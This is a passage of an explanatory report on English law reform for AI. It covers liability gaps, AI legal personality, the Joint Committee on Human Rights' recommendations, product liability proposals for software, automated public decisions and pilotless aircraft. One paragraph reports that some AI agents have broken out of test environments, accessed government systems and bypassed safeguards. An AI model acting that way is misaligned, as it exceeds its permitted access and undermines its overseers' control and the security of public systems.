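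An official who relies on a system's faulty assessment may make an unlawful decision without realising it, so keeping a human decision-maker does not remove the difficulty. Public bodies that must give reasons may also be unable to give adequate ones. Sometimes a body's legal duty depends on a fact, such as whether a person who needs accommodation is a child. Courts defer somewhat to an official's judgement of age, but it is unclear how far they should defer to a machine's.

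Some philosophers call this a double standard, because people don't explain human decisions by pointing to neurons. The Commission mentions the objection in its notes but doesn't answer it. One answer is that courts have long tested officials' reasons against other evidence, but have no comparably reliable way to test a model's reasons.

### Reliance, oversight and training data

The limits of reliance on AI are fairly clear for lawyers, who must check the authorities they cite and risk professional sanctions, and even contempt proceedings, if they put invented cases before a court. Doctors have a harder problem, because overruling an accurate system can also harm a patient. Human review did not work as a safeguard in one study of chest X-rays that the Commission cites. An AI system working alone was right in 92 per cent of cases, radiologists alone in 74 per cent and radiologists with AI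 help in 72 per cent.

Too little oversight is also dangerous. Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts was unlawful and caused serious harm, which led to a Royal Commission. In English law, officials who follow a system's output out of habit may "fetter their discretion", meaning they give up the individual judgement the law requires of them.

Training data raise separate issues. Developers train models on huge collections that include copyrighted works and personal data, and people can hardly give informed consent to uses that nobody can explain. The data may also contain bias. One American algorithm used past healthcare spending to estimate patients' needs. Black patients were often sicker than white patients with the same spending, so the algorithm identified too few of the very sick Black patients as needing extra care. Researchers could find the fault because they knew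 which measure the algorithm used. A public body using a modern opaque model may be unable to find such a fault, but it must still comply with equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or gender bias.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Many of these problems arise because nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system. The Commission therefore ends the paper with the "perhaps radical" option of giving some systems legal personality. This status can take different forms. Companies have it but with fewer rights than people, and temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have a form of it.

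The Commission lists three reasons for giving AI systems legal personality. It could fill liability gaps, separate liability could encourage developers to innovate, and a system might learn to avoid behaviour that made it liable. However, developers could use such systems as "liability shields", and claims against a system would be worth bringing only if it held money, which would be complicated to arrange. The innovation argument and the shield objection describe the same effect, because the victim loses whatever protection the developer gains unless the system has enough money to pay.

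A spam filter seems an unlikely candidate for legal personality, but an AI agent is more plausible. Theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as criteria, but the Commission does not say where it would draw the line. It also leaves open whether a system would have owners with limited liability, as a company does. If so, the owners would probably have to register it and disclose who controls it. A system without owners would still need some form of identification, and the courts would need a way to punish it for crimes. Its duty of care would also be hard to define, because it makes little sense to compare a system with a reasonable professional when it is better than people at some things and worse at others.

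The Commission doubts that any current AI system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but expects the option to receive more attention as the technology improves.

### Reception and later events

The press concentrated on these last few pages. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reported that the paper "suggests" the option, and New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) wrote that the Commission had "floated the idea". Both added that the paper contained no specific proposals. The Commission did not propose legal personality for AI, though a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have thought it had. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* gave a fuller account, including the doubts about current systems.

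Most of the published response summarised the paper without arguing with it. One exception was *Should AI be declared a separate legal personality?*, a sceptical, humorous column by Strigberger, a retired Canadian litigator. Later research on AI personhood contains more substantial arguments, but none of it was written as a reply to the Commission.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank develops the worry about liability shields in a paper abstracted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide its business among many of them and leave each with very little money. A minimum capital requirement for each entity would then achieve little. Many entities might also run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. The company-style registration that the Commission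 mentions would not prevent either problem.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose any form of personhood for AI, including one modelled on companies. The legal scholars Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also reject AI personhood, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They argue that liability must ultimately fall on people or existing kinds of legal person, but they reject the view that AI systems are mere tools.

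Events have somewhat strengthened the case for a new legal status. The Commission wrote in mid-2025 that AI models cannot check their answers against an understanding of the world, and its main example of an agent was one that books holidays. Current agents routinely test their own work, for instance by running the code they have written. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), some agents have also broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

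These incidents make it harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen harm or was unaware of the risk, but they may also make it harder to find a defendant. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his co-authors, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), warn of agents whose principal (the person they act for) is hidden or does not exist. They also discuss "legal bodies" for such agents. The Commission's examples, by contrast, all involve a known company that built or used the system.

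### The Joint Committee's answers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took firmer positions on many of the same questions. It began its inquiry in July 2025, the month the discussion paper came out, and received more than 70 written submissions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called the existing law "patchy and confused". It also found that powerful developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm.

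| Question the Law Commission left open | Joint Committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Should duties come from the courts, from regulators' guidance or from a general AI statute? | The government should bring in an AI bill, with heavier duties for riskier systems. |
| Who in the supply chain should be responsible? | Those who design, develop or deploy a system should all carry out due diligence, according to their role and the gravity of the risk. |
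| How much human oversight is enough? | The mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. |
| How can people challenge opaque decisions? | The law should require disclosure of when and how organisations use AI, and a single statutory regulator should take up concerns. |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants to ban some uses of AI and require prior approval for other high-risk systems, according to its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). These measures are meant to prevent harm, whereas the Commission mostly asked who is liable after harm occurs. They would not close every liability gap. The robot's makers had already tested it thoroughly and followed every standard, so a duty of due diligence would not by itself give the injured infant a claim.

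The government had two months to respond. The deadline passed in November without any commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry. The group has joined others in urging ministers to act. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

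## Product liability, automated public decisions and aviation

The Commission is already working on product liability, one part of the redress problem, and published a consultation paper on it on 8 October 2026. The proposals are provisional, and anyone can comment on them until 14 January 2027. The final report is due in late 2027, and ministers will have to respond to it because the project is part of the Fourteenth Programme.

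### From the 1977 report to the 1987 Act

*Liability for Defective Products* (1977), written jointly with the Scottish Law Commission, was the Commission's first report on the subject. At that time, someone injured by a product they had not bought generally had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. The two Commissions recommended strict liability for personal injury, so that the producer would have to pay even if it had taken all reasonable care. They also opposed exempting producers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered.

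Parliament did not act until a 1985 European directive required it to. It then passed Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which introduced strict liability but gave producers the defence that the Commissions had opposed.

A claimant under the Act must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Claims are mainly brought against the manufacturer, a company that sells the product under its own brand, or the importer. A shop is liable only if it fails to identify its own supplier or the producer when the injured person asks. The Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property worth more than £275. According to Legal 500, a guide to law firms and legal practice, it does not cover damage to business property or to the defective product itself.

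### Why software fits badly

The Act defines a product as goods or electricity. A car's braking software comes inside the car, which is plainly a product, but a downloaded app comes without a physical object, so a court might decide that it is not a product. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) lists this problem first among the issues for the review.

A product is defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". Courts consider how the producer marketed it, what warnings came with it and what people could reasonably be expected to do with it. This test works well enough for a kettle whose handle breaks off, but it is harder to say how often the public is entitled to expect an AI system to be wrong, particularly one that behaves differently as it learns. If the system is opaque, the claimant may also be unable to prove what went wrong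 inside it.

The Act judges safety at the moment of supply, which causes further trouble with products that change afterwards. A developer may update an app every week for years, but if a fault emerges only after supply, the claimant may have no claim. Under the Act, a product is also not defective merely because a safer one came out later. The Law Commission calls this rule the "State of the Art" defence and asks whether it still makes sense for a product that its producer can improve after selling it.

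Lawyers often use the same name for a different rule, under which a producer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of supply. Producers can also argue that the defect did not exist when they supplied the product, or that it resulted from complying with a legal requirement.

Finally, a long-stop bars any claim made more than ten years after the product was supplied, even if the injury has not appeared by then. It is unclear whether a software update starts a new ten-year period.

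### What the Commission proposes

The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists the main provisional proposals, most of which respond directly to these problems.

| Issue | The 1987 Act | Provisional proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Software and AI | Covers goods and electricity, so downloads are doubtful | Software and AI systems count as products, and downloading counts as supply |
| Online platforms | No specific provision | Design components and features of social media and other platforms count as products |
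| Who may be liable | Mainly producers, own-brand sellers and importers | Adds online marketplaces, fulfilment services (which store and ship goods for sellers) and UK authorised representatives |
| Proof of defect | The claimant must prove it | A presumption of defect, which the defendant can rebut, and a "risk-sharing mechanism" in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty |
| Property | Private property only | Adds property that people use both privately and for work |
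| Data | No specific provision | Compensation for destroyed or corrupted data |
| Long-stop | Ten years from supply | 25 years for latent harm, and a new period when a producer substantially modifies a product |

The Commission also wants a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect and a new one for compensating psychiatric harm. Together with the proposal on platforms, the psychiatric harm framework could matter a great deal to social media companies. A user might claim that the design of a feed, rather than any particular post, had made them ill. Causation would still be hard to prove, because many other things affect a person's mental health.

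Most of these changes would extend the existing scheme to new products and defendants. The presumption of defect would alter the balance between the parties, and its effect depends heavily on how courts interpret "exceptional". The presumption could apply to most serious claims about AI if any opaque model qualifies, but if courts reserve it for rare cases, most claimants will still need expensive experts to examine the system.

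### A wrong dose from a health app

A woman with diabetes pays for an app that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. She downloads it from an online store. The developer is based abroad and has built the app on another company's general-purpose model. One evening the app recommends ten times the correct dose. She follows its advice and has a seizure that leaves her with a lasting injury.

Under the present Act, her claim could fail at the first step because the app may not be a product. If the same software had come inside an insulin pump, she could have sued the pump's manufacturer. She could sue the app's developer in negligence, but, as with the cleaning robot, that claim could fail if the developer had tested the app thoroughly.

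She may have a stronger claim in contract. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, and the trader that supplied it is liable without proof of fault. This right belongs to the buyer, so if her teenage son had used the app instead, he would normally have no such claim. A contractual claim is also worth little if the trader has no money or is beyond the practical reach of an English court.

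Under the Commission's proposals, the app would count as a product and the download as a supply. The developer would be the obvious defendant. If the developer were abroad but had a UK authorised representative, she might be able to sue the representative instead. The online store might be liable as a marketplace, depending on the final scheme's conditions for marketplaces. She could also consider suing the company that made the general-purpose model, since the existing Act makes producers of defective components liable.

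She would still have to prove that she took the recommended dose and that it caused her injury. Hospital records and the app's history might be enough. To prove the defect, she could argue that people are entitled to expect a dosing app not to recommend a dangerous overdose. The developer might reply that she had entered her blood sugar incorrectly and that the app had worked as intended. If nobody could reproduce the recommendation, she could ask the court to presume a defect and require the developer to disprove it.

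The developer's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect would probably fail. In a 2001 case about blood infected with hepatitis C, the High Court held that this defence was unavailable once a risk was known, even if no test could find the infected bags. AI systems are well known to give confident wrong answers sometimes, so a developer would struggle to argue that the general risk was undiscoverable.

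A better defence might be that the defect did not exist when the developer supplied the app. If a later update introduced the fault, the result would depend on how the Commission adapts this defence to digital products. It would be odd if the developer could avoid liability because of its own update. The developer would have a much stronger argument if another company had substantially modified the app. The court would consider a warning to check every dose with a nurse when deciding how much safety users could expect, but the warning would not be a complete defence. If the woman had ignored an obvious error, the court could also reduce her damages.

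### Objections from both sides

Some lawyers doubt that AI requires much new law. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers the common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Courts can extend existing principles case by case. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that English law does not cover AI, but it gives less help to someone who is injured before the courts have settled the point and must pay for the test case.

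Producers are likely to find the presumption of defect the most worrying proposal. A developer may understand an opaque model's answer no better than the claimant does, and could find it almost impossible to prove that the model was not defective. But the developer chose to sell the system and holds its test results and usage records. If neither side can explain an accident, it seems fairer for the business to bear the loss, because it could insure against it and spread the cost among its customers.

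The 25-year limit would make it harder for insurers to estimate how many claims will arrive and when. Producers would also have to keep technical records for much longer. The Law Commission has undertaken to consider innovation as well as consumer protection, which Freshfields, a large commercial law firm, welcomed as one of the more positive parts of the terms of reference.

Claimants' lawyers think the law already favours business too much. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) called for reform in its response to the Commission's 2021 consultation, *Building the 14th Programme of Law Reform*. It set out more detailed complaints in *The UK's new product safety framework* (2026), a response to a separate government consultation four months before the Commission published its proposals.

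APIL wants the law to treat online marketplaces as producers, because the seller may be untraceable or insolvent. The Commission's proposal to add marketplaces to the list of potential defendants would partly achieve this. APIL also expects AI to make it harder to find the right defendant. If a fridge with built-in AI software causes harm, for example, the fridge's manufacturer and the software company may blame each other, and the software company may be abroad.

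APIL wants to reform or remove the defence for undiscoverable defects, which it thinks will especially harm claimants as AI changes quickly. The Commission would instead keep all the existing defences and update them for digital products. The infected blood case suggests that APIL may overstate the danger where a type of failure is already familiar, but the defence could still protect a developer whose system failed in an entirely new way.

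APIL makes a stronger point about regulatory approval, which courts have treated as significant evidence that a product is not defective, even though for many products the safety mark rests on the manufacturer's own assessment. APIL wants a regulator's recall of a product to create a presumption of defect, and it wants product liability insurance to be compulsory. Neither idea is among the Commission's main proposals. Without insurance, a 25-year right to sue a software company may be worth very little, since few such companies last that long.

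### The European comparison

The European Union has already made many of the same changes. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including updates and AI, as Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains. The directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data, sets a 25-year limit for latent injuries and creates presumptions that help claimants in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date.

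The directive does not apply in England and Wales, but a British company that sells an app in France will have to comply with it there. This weakens the argument that the Commission's proposals would impose wholly new costs on exporters, though a company that sells only in Britain could still object. The proposal to treat the design features of social media platforms as products goes further than the directive's express definition, which mentions software but not platform design.

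### Automated decisions by public bodies

Product liability compensates people for injury and damage. It gives no remedy when a public body's software wrongly refuses someone a benefit or a visa. If there is no right of appeal, that person's usual remedy is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the public body acted lawfully.

The Commission thinks judicial review is poorly suited to automated decisions because judges developed it for human officials. An opaque system's reasons are difficult to discover, and a claimant normally has at most three months to start a case. Courts also tend to examine one decision at a time, largely on written evidence, but a fault in an automated system may affect thousands of people and be visible only to someone who can compare their cases.

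The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, which means many do not know there is anything to challenge. The committee also heard evidence about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect those from ethnic minorities.

Two legal charities have pressed similar points. The Public Law Project keeps a public register of automated tools in government, because people cannot contest a system they have never heard of. It has also challenged the Home Office over a tool that selects couples for sham marriage investigations, and that flagged some nationalities much more often than others. JUSTICE argued in its 2025 report *AI in Our Justice System* that everyone who develops or uses AI in the justice system should have a duty to act responsibly, considering human rights and the rule of law from the design stage onwards.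 This would address problems before a system makes decisions, which judicial review rarely does.

The existing law does contain some safeguards. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, came into force in February 2026. It applies when an organisation uses personal data to make a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must then:

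- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

If a council's software refuses a disabled man a parking permit and no official considers his case, he can use all these rights. If an official genuinely makes the decision after looking at the software's recommendation, Article 22C does not apply, even if the recommendation was wrong and strongly influenced the official. The article also does not require the council to publish how the system works or check whether it has treated other disabled applicants unfairly. Equality law and other data protection duties cover some of this, but an applicant may struggle to find out whether the council has complied with them.

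These gaps explain why a project might be useful, but five years after first suggesting the topic, the Commission does not appear to have published any proposals. Projects included in a programme do not always start quickly either. In early 2026 the Ministry of Justice noted that some from the 2017 programme had still not begun.

### Aircraft without pilots

The aviation autonomy project began when the Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates aviation safety, asked the Commission to review the law on drones and advanced air vehicles, such as electric passenger aircraft that take off vertically. The Commission opened its consultation in 2024.

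The aviation review starts from a similar problem to the automated vehicles review. Aviation law gives many duties to the pilot in command, and someone else must hold them if software flies the aircraft. But aviation needs fewer new institutions than road transport did. A regulator already certifies aircraft and licenses operators, and specialist investigators look for the causes of accidents without assigning blame. Section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 also generally makes the owner of an aircraft liable, without proof of fault, for damage it causes on the ground.

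Solutions for self-driving cars will not always work for aircraft. A self-driving car whose user fails to take over can slow down and stop in its lane, whereas an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches somewhere safe to land. One remote pilot might also supervise several drones at once, so it may be unrealistic to expect that person to take control of all of them in an emergency.
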